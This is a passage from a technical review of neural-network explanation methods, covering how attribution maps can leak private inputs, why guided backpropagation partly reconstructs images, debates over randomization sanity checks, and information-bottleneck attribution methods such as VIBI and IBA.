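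Reconstruction quality also depended on the type of map. It was lowest for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network, and slightly higher for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM, which combines the activity of the network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap, gave better reconstructions than either, and input times gradient gave the best. Zhao and colleagues attribute this last result to the multiplication, which copies pixel values into the map, as Smilkov and colleagues had warned.

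The Grad-CAM result shows that the size of a map doesn't reliably indicate how much people can recover from it. For the emotion classifier, decoders reconstructed faces better from Grad-CAM maps, which had only 256 scores each, than from gradient maps, which had 16,384.

Zhao and colleagues also found that reconstruction improved when more of the map's highlighted area fell on the face. They call such maps more relevant, but overlap with the face measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that existing studies do not support a general rule that richer or more faithful explanations leak more. Extra detail increases the risk when a particular attack can use it.

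### Privacy defences and their cost

Xinjian Luo and colleagues define perfect security as zero information about each feature, whereas Róisín Luo and colleagues want to raise the mutual information between inputs and explanations. These aims need not conflict when a developer inspects a map of a public photograph, because the developer already has the input. But if someone receives an explanation of private data that they are not allowed to see, a method chosen for its high mutual information could be the worst choice for the privacy of the person whose data it explains.

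Rounding the scores is the simplest way to reduce the information. Xinjian Luo and colleagues rounded each feature's Shapley values to 5, 10 or 20 levels. This made recovery harder for the decoder without population data but had little effect on the decoder with it. With five levels and the 14 features of the census data, there are about 6 billion possible explanations for fewer than 50,000 records, so nearly every record can still have a unique explanation. Coarser rounding would hide more, but people with different circumstances would start to receive identical explanations.

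Publishing fewer scores protects the features left out but leaves them unexplained, and it doesn't protect the features whose scores are published. When Xinjian Luo and colleagues released only the most important fifth of the Shapley values for the census data, the average error in recovering those features was 0.082, compared with 0.091 across all features when they released every value.

Differential privacy adds enough noise that changing one record in a dataset barely changes the probability of any result. Xinjian Luo and colleagues reject it as a defence because applying it to the record being explained would require any two people to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations. Training the model with differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, it protects the people in the training data, who may not include the person asking for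 an explanation.

Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, measured how noise affects both reconstruction and the quality of explanations. DPGD-Explain fits a simple linear model around the input, much as LIME does, and adds noise to protect the reference data used in the fitting. On the census data, the noise lowered the share of features a decoder recovered, though it stayed above random guessing. The noise also made the explanations worse. For a film review containing the words "worst" and "awful", the noiseless version gave both words negative scores, while the noisy version, even with relatively little noise, did not properly explain their effect.

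In an example from a larger set of film reviews, Toma and Kikuchi found that noise made recovery harder, although their initial measure had shown more success with noise. They suspected that this measure was misleading, because each input recorded which of 500 common words a review contained, and most were absent. A decoder impaired by noise could therefore score well by answering "absent" almost every time. They then plotted how well the decoder separated present from absent words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.72 without noise and 0.57 with it.

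*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Adding noise to explanations, capping extreme scores and masking parts of the maps cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent across 15 explanation methods, with an average loss of explanation quality of no more than 3.3 per cent. However, the paper measured leakage by whether an attacker could tell that an image had been in the training data. An explanation could hide that completely and still allow someone to reconstruct the image.

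Restricting who can see an explanation doesn't reduce its quality for the intended recipient. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting access and deleting them after a set time. But these controls can't protect the input once the recipient shares the explanation.

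## Can an informative map be unfaithful, or a faithful map uninformative?

Both are possible. Suppose an attribution method ignored the model and returned the input photograph as its map. The map's mutual information with the input would be H(X), the most any map can have, and its explanation certainty would be 1. But the map would be the same for a trained network, an untrained one and one trained on the wrong labels, so it couldn't help anyone understand any of them. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, comes close to this. In contrast, the gradient of a linear model describes the model exactly but carries no information about the input.

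### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Software computes a network's gradient backwards, from the output to the pixels. At each ReLU, it either passes on the number that arrives from the layers above or replaces it with zero. Let a be the ReLU's input when the network processes the image, and let R be the gradient arriving from above. The plain gradient, an older method called DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ only in when they pass R on:

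| Method | Passes R on if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 |

The plain gradient follows ordinary calculus, since a ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Guided backpropagation adds the condition R > 0, which discards every unit whose activity lowers the score. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1), the plain gradient is (1, −1). Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), as if the output did not depend on the second feature.

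Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that this is because it partly reconstructs the image. Their Theorem 1 covers a three-layer network: the input, a layer of N convolutional filters with ReLUs, and a fully connected output layer. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, so the network has learned nothing. The argument runs as follows:

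1. Each filter w responds to a small patch y of the image if w·y > 0. A weight V connects that response to the score of the class being explained.
2. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond and have a positive V. The patch's contribution to the map is the sum of V·w over those filters.
3. With many filters, this sum is close to N times its average. V and w are independent, so the average is a product of two averages. The average of V, counting negative values as zero, is c/√(2π).
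4. Filters that respond to the patch all point partly in its direction. Their components in other directions cancel out, which leaves an average of c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the patch's length as a vector.
5. The patch therefore contributes about N·c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖, which is a rescaled copy of the patch. Adding up the overlapping copies gives approximately the original image.

The last step assumes that all patches have the same length, which Nie and colleagues describe as an ideal case. Without this assumption, the map is a copy of the image with faint patches strengthened and strong ones weakened. In either case the result doesn't depend on the class, because V has the same distribution for every class.

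The recovery works because each filter covers only a small patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands of filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with only 64 filters recovered a photograph of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

In their Theorem 2, Nie and colleagues state that the plain gradient and DeconvNet both produce approximately random noise in the same network. For the plain gradient, positive and negative values of V cancel out. They conclude that neither map preserves information about the input. For a fixed network, which the definition of explanation certainty assumes, this is true of DeconvNet but not of the plain gradient. DeconvNet ignores whether a filter responded to the image, so its map in this network is the same for every image.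 The plain gradient includes only the filters that responded, so two images that activate different filters will generally have different maps. Someone who knows the weights could use these maps to tell the images apart as reliably as with maps that look like photographs, even though these look like noise.

Trained networks behave differently because their filters respond to some patches, such as those containing edges, and ignore others. Guided backpropagation then recovers only part of the image. So does DeconvNet if the network has max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Nie and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet:

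- For 10,000 images, they explained two randomly chosen class scores and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods.
- They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed greatly, while the other two hardly changed.
- They kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the later layers random weights. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as for the fully trained network.

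The panda test is the weakest of the three, because plain gradients often differ sharply between nearly identical images even when the prediction stays the same. The other two are more convincing, and indicate that guided backpropagation shows which patches get through the convolutional filters but not how the later layers use them to choose a class.

Other methods that modify the gradient have a similar problem. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, for some of these methods, the backward calculation multiplies a chain of matrices whose product approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the map has the same pattern regardless of the signal from later layers. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), this proof requires matrices with no negative entries, so it doesn't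 cover guided backpropagation. The 2025 paper offers a more general theory with milder assumptions.

### Randomization tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

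Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to a large ImageNet network and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test its maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. In the weight test, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

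The digit's outline stays visible because the map multiplies the gradient by the input, and random weights change only the gradient. About 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit image are black and always score zero, so the digit's shape appears whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Some attribution maps looked strikingly similar to this output. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar and the least sensitive to randomization.

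An edge detector can keep all the information in an image. Nie and colleagues used one for comparison that subtracts from each pixel the pixel to its left. If pixels outside the image count as 0, a row with brightness values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. The running sum of these numbers from left to right is the original row. The signed edge map therefore has the maximum mutual information with the input, even though it is computed without a model.

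Edges can also appear in a plain gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. This pattern is usually the same throughout a uniform area and different at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. The map correctly shows the model's sensitivities, but the edges in it don't show that training taught the model to look for edges.

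### Problems with the tests and proposed repairs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an early version of this work in *A Note about*, arguing that Integrated Gradients appeared to fail because the comparison ignored signs and included pixels that always score zero. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions in both lists is set to zero. When they counted only the non-black pixels of 50 digits, randomizing the output layer's weights reduced the correlation between absolute scores to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42, so the input alone can account for the remaining similarity.

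The choice of images can also affect the result. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, a map that highlights the digit may be right for both a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from that for a random one. In one, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

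This result and that of Nie and colleagues can both hold, because Nie and colleagues compared classes within one network, while Yona and Greenfeld compared networks. Training can change which parts of an image get through the filters, even if nearly the same parts get through for every class within one network. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failing the weight test on one task doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general.

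Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and a deletion test rank methods very differently. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. It is good at finding regions that matter to a prediction but bad at showing why the network chose one class over another, so calling it unfaithful is too simple. A deletion test that explains only one class per image can't detect this weakness in distinguishing classes.

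Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that the weight test favours noisy maps. It often compares maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to zero when two maps are unrelated. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score, even though its maps contained no information about the input or the model.

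The second reason is that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another and random weights connect both to the next layer. If the stronger unit contributes positively, the weaker one matches or exceeds its contribution only about 3 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the output can also remain similar when that layer's weights are random. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank methods.

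Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. This reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The other compares the entropy of the scores in a map before and after randomizing the whole network:

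q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, and a larger increase counts as better. It measures how evenly the scores within one map spread over the bins, so moving the scores to different pixels would not affect it. This makes it a different quantity from the mutual information between maps and inputs.

The entropy version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result. It usually ranked random maps low, but in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad even lower. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test for reliability by checking whether small disturbances left its results unchanged and large ones changed them. One of the two repaired versions was the most reliable in all 16 comparisons, but no version scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences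 were small.

Another approach is to repair the attribution method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies input times gradient. For a network trained on random labels, the original method's map still showed the shape of a handwritten 3, which the modified version removed.

Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, though mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey consider passing it necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same position after applying the test to a weather model, where random weights made the maps from three methods nearly constant.

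Recent results still depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the SplitLRP explanation maps from before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

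*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the trained model's maps with those of a randomized model and also correlates both with the input. The same control would be useful for the results of Róisín Luo and colleagues. If an untrained network's maps had as much mutual information with the photographs as a trained network's maps, pixel dropping's high values would not be evidence that its maps show what the network learned.

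### A faithful map with no information about the input

The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input. For f(x₁, x₂) = 5x₁ + x₂, it is always (5, 1). A map that never changes has zero entropy, and mutual information can't exceed the map's entropy, so I(X;Z) = 0 and the map doesn't increase explanation certainty.

Yet the map gives the model's sensitivities exactly. If the features fall by δ₁ and δ₂, it predicts that the output will fall by 5δ₁ + δ₂, which is always correct. Its infidelity is therefore zero, the best possible score, whichever changes the test uses.

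Adebayo and colleagues use linear models to show that the plain gradient depends on the weights. They note that SmoothGrad gives the same map because it averages identical gradients. The gradient integration that Róisín Luo and colleagues study also gives this map, but with any minus signs removed. Gaussian noise, brightness scaling and pixel dropping all produce (5, 1) here, so Luo and colleagues' comparison would give every method a mutual information of zero.

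Multiplying by the input changes this completely. At the input (1, 10), the output is 15 and input times gradient gives (5, 10). Anyone who knows the weights can divide the scores by 5 and 1 to recover the input, so the map now carries all the information in X. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. (The formula that Adebayo and colleagues print for the linear case has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't follow from their definition.)

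The two maps measure different quantities. The gradient gives the change in the output per unit change in each feature, and this is larger for the first feature. Input times gradient gives each feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, and the second feature contributes more. Both maps are exact for what they measure, so the additional information about the input doesn't make the second map more faithful.

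The more informative map does score better on the deletion test for this input. Setting the second feature to zero lowers the output by 10, while setting the first to zero lowers it by only 5, so the gradient ranks the features in the wrong order. The effect of deleting a feature depends on its value. If both features always lay between 1 and 2, deleting the first would lower the output by at least 5 and deleting the second by at most 2. The gradient would then rank the features correctly for every input, even though it would still contain no information about the input.

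Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p, is a slightly less extreme case. Its gradient is p(1 − p) times the weight vector. Only the factor p(1 − p) varies between inputs, even for images with thousands of pixels, so someone who already knows the prediction learns nothing more about the image from the map.

In these examples, the mutual information of the gradient reflects how much the model's sensitivities vary across inputs, not how accurately the map reports them. I(X;Z) also treats the model as fixed, so it doesn't measure information about the model, which may be what a user most wants to learn. For example, someone who doesn't know the linear model can read all its weights off a single gradient map, but I(X;Z) doesn't count that information.

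### Relabelling the scores

Mutual information also stays the same if someone rewrites a map in a way that others can undo. Let W = g(Z), where g is a one-to-one function, so that each map has its own rewritten version. W depends on the input only through Z, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z)

But g has an inverse, so Z = g⁻¹(W) also depends on the input only through W, and the same rule gives

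I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;W)

The two must therefore be equal. Explanation certainty doesn't change either, because W and Z are consistent with exactly the same inputs.

One such function reverses the order of the scores. The model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ outputs 7 at the input (1, 1, 1), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the scores (4, 2, 1). Subtracting every score from 5 gives (1, 3, 4), which ranks the least important feature first. The table shows the output as a deletion test sets the features to zero, from highest to lowest score in each map.

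| Features deleted | Original map | Reversed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The original order is the best possible and the reversed order is the worst. The area under the curve, as a share of the largest possible area, is 0.36 for the original map and 0.64 for the reversed one, and lower is better. The reversed map also does worse on the insertion test, where higher is better, with an area of 0.36 compared with 0.64 for the original.

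The same applies to photographs: if Róisín Luo and colleagues had reversed the scores in every pixel-dropping map, the mutual information would have stayed the same, but the maps would have ranked the least important pixels first. Pixel-level information would also have stayed the same, as long as the histogram bins were reversed along with the scores. A measure that depends only on I(X;Z) therefore cannot distinguish a faithful map from its reverse.

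This is because mutual information counts everything an ideal reader could work out from a map, and an ideal reader could undo the reversal. People and deletion tests treat high scores as marking important features. The ideal reader would learn as much from the photograph as from any explanation, because anyone with the photograph and the model can compute every attribution map that depends only on those two. Explanations are useful because they save people that work.

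## Should an explanation carry more information about its input, or less?

Explanations save people work by leaving things out, which is a reason to want them to carry less information about the input. Róisín Luo and colleagues recommend maximizing I(X;Z), but other researchers prefer it to be low. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat a low value as a sign that an explanation is simple, and several attribution methods minimize an information term when computing an explanation.

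### Low information as simplicity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez split an explanation method into two stages. A feature extractor turns the raw input into features that people can understand, for example by sorting exact measurements into ranges. An explainer such as LIME then scores those features. In their metric, Z is the output of the first stage.

One argument for carrying less information starts from research in cognitive science, which found that people prefer explanations that are simple and apply to many cases. An extractor that gives many inputs the same explanation Z discards detail, so the mutual information between input and explanation, I(X;Z), is low and each explanation covers more cases. Fidelity is measured separately, by how much information Z carries about the model's output, and should stay as high as possible. Z can't carry more information about the output than about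 the input, so an extractor that discards too much detail must eventually lose information about the output too.

They tried this on the handwriting records of medieval copyists. The model was a small decision tree that named the copyist from 10 measurements and was right 60 per cent of the time. Anyone can read a tree's rules directly, so they had the true explanation for comparison. They took one record, which the tree had wrongly assigned to copyist 7, and ran LIME with three versions of the features: one unchanged, one with three randomly chosen features overwritten with −10, far outside the normal range, and one with every feature sorted into ranges. The last column of the table gives LIME's own measure of how well it approximated the tree around this record.

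| Features | Information about input | Information about output | LIME's fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Randomly corrupted | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Sorted into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With unchanged features, LIME's top-ranked features included all those in the tree's rules for copyist 7. With corrupted features, LIME made mistakes, especially about which features counted for copyist 7 and which counted against. Features sorted into ranges carried the least information about the input, but they gave an explanation closer to the true rules than corrupted features did.

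The likely reason is that the two extractors lost different information. The rule that applied to this record requires a measurement called "exploitation" to be between 0.05 and 0.73. Sorting replaced the exact value of 0.41 with the range 0.33 to 0.71, which lies within those limits, so the range is enough to establish that the requirement is met. The corruption happened to overwrite the distance between columns, which the rule also uses.

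This result comes from a single record, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez judged the explanations by reading them. They warn that the information values may not fall steadily as explanations get worse. Information about the output did not reveal the corruption here either, since it was higher for the corrupted features than for the sorted ones. It was also slightly higher for the corrupted features than for the unchanged ones. The data-processing inequality rules this out, so some of the differences must be estimation error.

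The experiment also measured the features given to an explainer rather than the attribution map it produces. It didn't measure how much LIME's scores revealed about the record, so the table doesn't show whether a map should have high or low mutual information with its input. For maps too, though, the amount of information lost matters less than whether the model's decision depended on that information.

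Another of their metrics, effective complexity, does apply to attribution scores. It counts how many of the top-ranked features must stay fixed for the prediction to hold while the others vary. For one news excerpt, the count was 6 words for Integrated Gradients, 13 for input times gradient and 17 for the plain gradient. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez then kept those words and replaced the rest with random ones. The network predicted the same topic 75 to 77 per cent of the time, whichever method had chosen the words. The six words therefore worked about as well as the 17, and would apply to many more articles.

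*Unifying VXAI* sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. It lists input mutual information under parsimony and follows Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, its only source for this metric, in treating lower values as better. It also rejects a metric that rewards saliency maps for resembling the input, on the grounds that returning the input or an edge map explains little.

But the same review includes a metric, input contrastivity, that measures the share of inputs, or pairs of inputs, that receive different explanations, with higher scores being better. If every record gets a different map, contrastivity is perfect, but I(X;Z) is at its maximum, which is the worst score for parsimony.

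### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a general way to trade these aims off in 2000. Their information bottleneck looks for the Z that maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

where β sets the price of each bit of information about the input. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) made this practical for neural networks by deriving a lower bound on the objective that ordinary training can raise. To explain a model, researchers use the model output Ŷ as Y.

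In the product model with two coin-flip features, the plain gradient carries 2 bits about the input and 0.81 bits about the output. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline carries 0.81 bits about each. With β = 0.5, the gradient scores 0.81 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.19 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.41. The gradient's extra 1.19 bits about the input lower its score and add nothing about the output. If β is above 1, a blank map scores highest, because each bit about the input then subtracts more from the score than it can add.

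However, a note that just states the model's output also scores 0.41, the highest possible score for this model and β, even though it explains nothing. A bottleneck method therefore also has to restrict the form of Z, and the quality of the explanation depends on that restriction.

### VIBI: selecting a few parts of the input

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, require the explanation to be a small selection from the input. Their method, VIBI, works as follows:

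1. Divide the input into chunks that a person can recognize, such as words or small patches of pixels.
2. Use one neural network, the explainer, to give each chunk a probability of selection. These probabilities are the attribution scores.
3. Draw k chunks with those probabilities and set the rest of the input to zero. The result is the explanation, t.
4. Use another network, the approximator, to predict the original model's output from t alone.
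5. Train both networks together so that the approximator is accurate and the selection reveals little about the input.

Neither information term is computable exactly, so Bang and colleagues replace each with a bound. Training has to raise the information about the output, so they use a lower bound, the average log probability that the approximator gives to the model's output. Training has to lower the information about the input, so they use an upper bound:

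I(X;t) ≤ E[KL(p(s|X) ‖ r(s))] + C

Here, s is the selection, p(s|X) is its probability according to the explainer, r(s) is a fixed distribution that ignores the input, C is a constant, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lowering a lower bound or raising an upper bound would guarantee nothing about the true value.

The penalty depends only on which chunks the explainer selects. If r always chose the first five words of a film review and the explainer did the same, the penalty would be zero, even though those words could reveal a lot about the review. The constant C has to account for what the words themselves reveal, and C is left out of training.

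Bang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the penalty with two explanations of a positive film review, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". They say that the first is redundant and has more mutual information with the review, so the penalty favours the second. The first is redundant, but redundancy normally means less information. More reviews would probably yield "great, great" than "great, thought-provoking", so the second explanation better narrows down which review it came from. The example therefore better supports wanting an explanation to carry more information about its input.

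Their experiments test the penalty directly by comparing VIBI with L2X, an earlier method that is equivalent to VIBI with β = 0. They measured how often the approximator matched the original model's output when given only the selected chunks. With β = 0.1, VIBI did better than L2X in nine of ten settings. The gain was between 4 and 19 percentage points on handwritten digits. On film reviews, it was at most 3 points, and in one setting VIBI was 3 points worse. These figures are from the best of three runs for each method. The test also shows only that another network can predict the output from the selected chunks, not that the original model relied on them.

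VIBI's selections were also somewhat more useful to people. Given five words from a review, crowd workers guessed whether the model had classified it as positive, negative or neutral. They were right 44.7 per cent of the time with VIBI and 33.8 to 35.6 per cent with L2X, LIME and SmoothGrad, which is close to the one-third expected from random guessing.

Bang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring whole words or patches departs from the strict theory, in which the most compressed explanation is best. They require them because people find such explanations easier to understand.

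### Information Bottleneck Attribution: measuring relevance in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, place the bottleneck inside the network being explained. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), replaces as much of the network's internal activity with noise as it can without losing the prediction:

1. Choose a layer and estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of each of its activations over many images.
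2. For the image to be explained, mix each activation R with noise: Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is drawn from N(μ, σ²). With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise passes.
3. Start with every λ at about 0.993, so that almost everything passes.
4. Adjust the λ values to minimize the classification loss plus β times an estimate of the information passed. This takes 10 steps, each with 10 different draws of noise.
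5. Calculate the information passed at each position, add it up over the layer's channels and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In one photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

The estimate in step 4 is an upper bound. The exact information depends on the distribution of Z over all images, P(Z), which is too hard to calculate, so Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution Q(Z) with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm gives

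I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the result. For an activation with a standard normal distribution and a fixed λ of 0.5, the first term is 0.64 bits and the second is 0.14, so the true information is their difference, 0.5 bits. The heatmap shows the first term for one image before averaging, so unusual activations score higher. At the same noise level, an activation of 2 scores 1.18 bits and an activation of 0 scores 0.46.

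An upper bound can show that a region is irrelevant. A score of zero means the network received only noise from that region and still made the prediction, so the region was not necessary. A high score proves less, because the bound may be loose. Róisín Luo and colleagues want to show that a map is informative, which requires a lower bound.

Schulz and colleagues also point out that a model may use a feature that isn't necessary for its output. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), and either feature is enough to produce that output. A bottleneck can therefore reduce the information it passes by blocking one feature and keeping the other. The blocked feature gets a score of zero even though the two are interchangeable. The resulting map also fails a deletion test, because deleting the top-ranked feature leaves the output at 1.

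To test the heatmaps, Schulz and colleagues removed square tiles from ImageNet photographs, once starting with the most relevant tiles and once with the least relevant. The degradation score is the area between the two resulting curves. Higher is better, and a random map scores 0. The table shows how the results for ResNet-50 change with how heavily the method penalizes information. k is the number of activations in the layer, and accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly with the noise added.

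| β | Information estimate per activation | Accuracy | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 2.500 | 0.760 | Not applicable |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.573 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.572 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.427 | 0.534 |

Raising β from 1/k to 10/k removed more than half of the remaining information and hardly changed the score. Raising β again removed evidence the network needed, and both accuracy and the score fell. On this test, removing more information did not steadily improve the score, and removing it below a certain level hurt.

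Accuracy rose from 76 to 98 per cent at the middle setting because the noise also suppressed evidence against the correct class. This can make the heatmap unfaithful when the original network misclassifies an image, because the bottleneck may block the evidence that caused the error. The heatmap then describes a correct decision that the network did not make.

With the middle setting, IBA scored higher than Guided Grad-CAM (0.565), which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and well above SmoothGrad (0.485) and Integrated Gradients (0.401). On VGG-16, IBA scored 0.582 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.555. With larger tiles on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than IBA. Schulz and colleagues searched for the IBA settings that gave the best degradation score but used the published settings for the other methods, so small leads for IBA are weak evidence that it is better.

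These results also don't show that a good map has little information about the input, because the method limits the information between the activations and their noisy copies, not between the image and the finished heatmap. A map could therefore meet both Schulz and colleagues' criterion, by showing that the network needs few bits, and Róisín Luo and colleagues' criterion, by being unique to its image.

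### Later bottleneck methods

*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang et al., 2021) addresses the problem with interchangeable features by introducing Inverse IBA. IBA looks for the least information that preserves a prediction, whereas Inverse IBA looks for the least information whose removal destroys it, so in the max example Inverse IBA has to mark both features. On one chest X-ray, IBA highlighted two regions with the highest severity rating, which were enough for the prediction. Inverse IBA highlighted every region with that rating and one with a milder rating. Inverse IBA also did better on the deletion test. A doctor checking for disease would probably want the longer list, although it is less compressed.

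IBA's heatmaps are blurry because they come from a deep, low-resolution layer. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer doesn't help, because the normal approximation becomes worse there and overstates the information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a photographed broom fades from the heatmap as the bottleneck approaches the input.

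Their method, InputIBA, first runs IBA at a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find a noise mask for the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer, and uses this mask as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck on the pixels. Each map takes 24 seconds. On ImageNet, InputIBA did better than the other methods in insertion and deletion tests. It also scored 0.476 for concentrating attribution inside boxes drawn around the objects, compared with 0.356 for IBA and 0.155 for Integrated Gradients, though this score measures plausibility.

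Zhang and colleagues also retrained a network after removing the top-ranked pixels, which avoids testing it on images unlike its training data. On small photographs, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than InputIBA. The gap closed when they blurred InputIBA's maps, so losing fine detail improved the score, but this may only show that maps that cover whole areas score better on this test.

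Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (2025), replace the normal approximation with a denoiser, the kind of network that image generators use to remove noise. One network chooses how much noise each pixel can take before the classifier loses confidence. The attribution score then comes from a known relationship between mutual information and the error of the best possible denoiser:

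I(X;Z) = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(γ′) dγ′

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio and mmse is the lowest achievable average squared error at each ratio. For a pixel with a standard normal distribution, the error is 1/(1 + γ), so a ratio of 3 gives 1 bit. A real denoiser makes larger errors than the best possible one, so the integral again tends to overestimate the information. The formula that Chen and colleagues use in practice also has a flaw. It integrates over the logarithm of the ratio but still starts at 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. It therefore gives only 0.5 bits in this example, and a negative score for any pixel with a ratio below 1.

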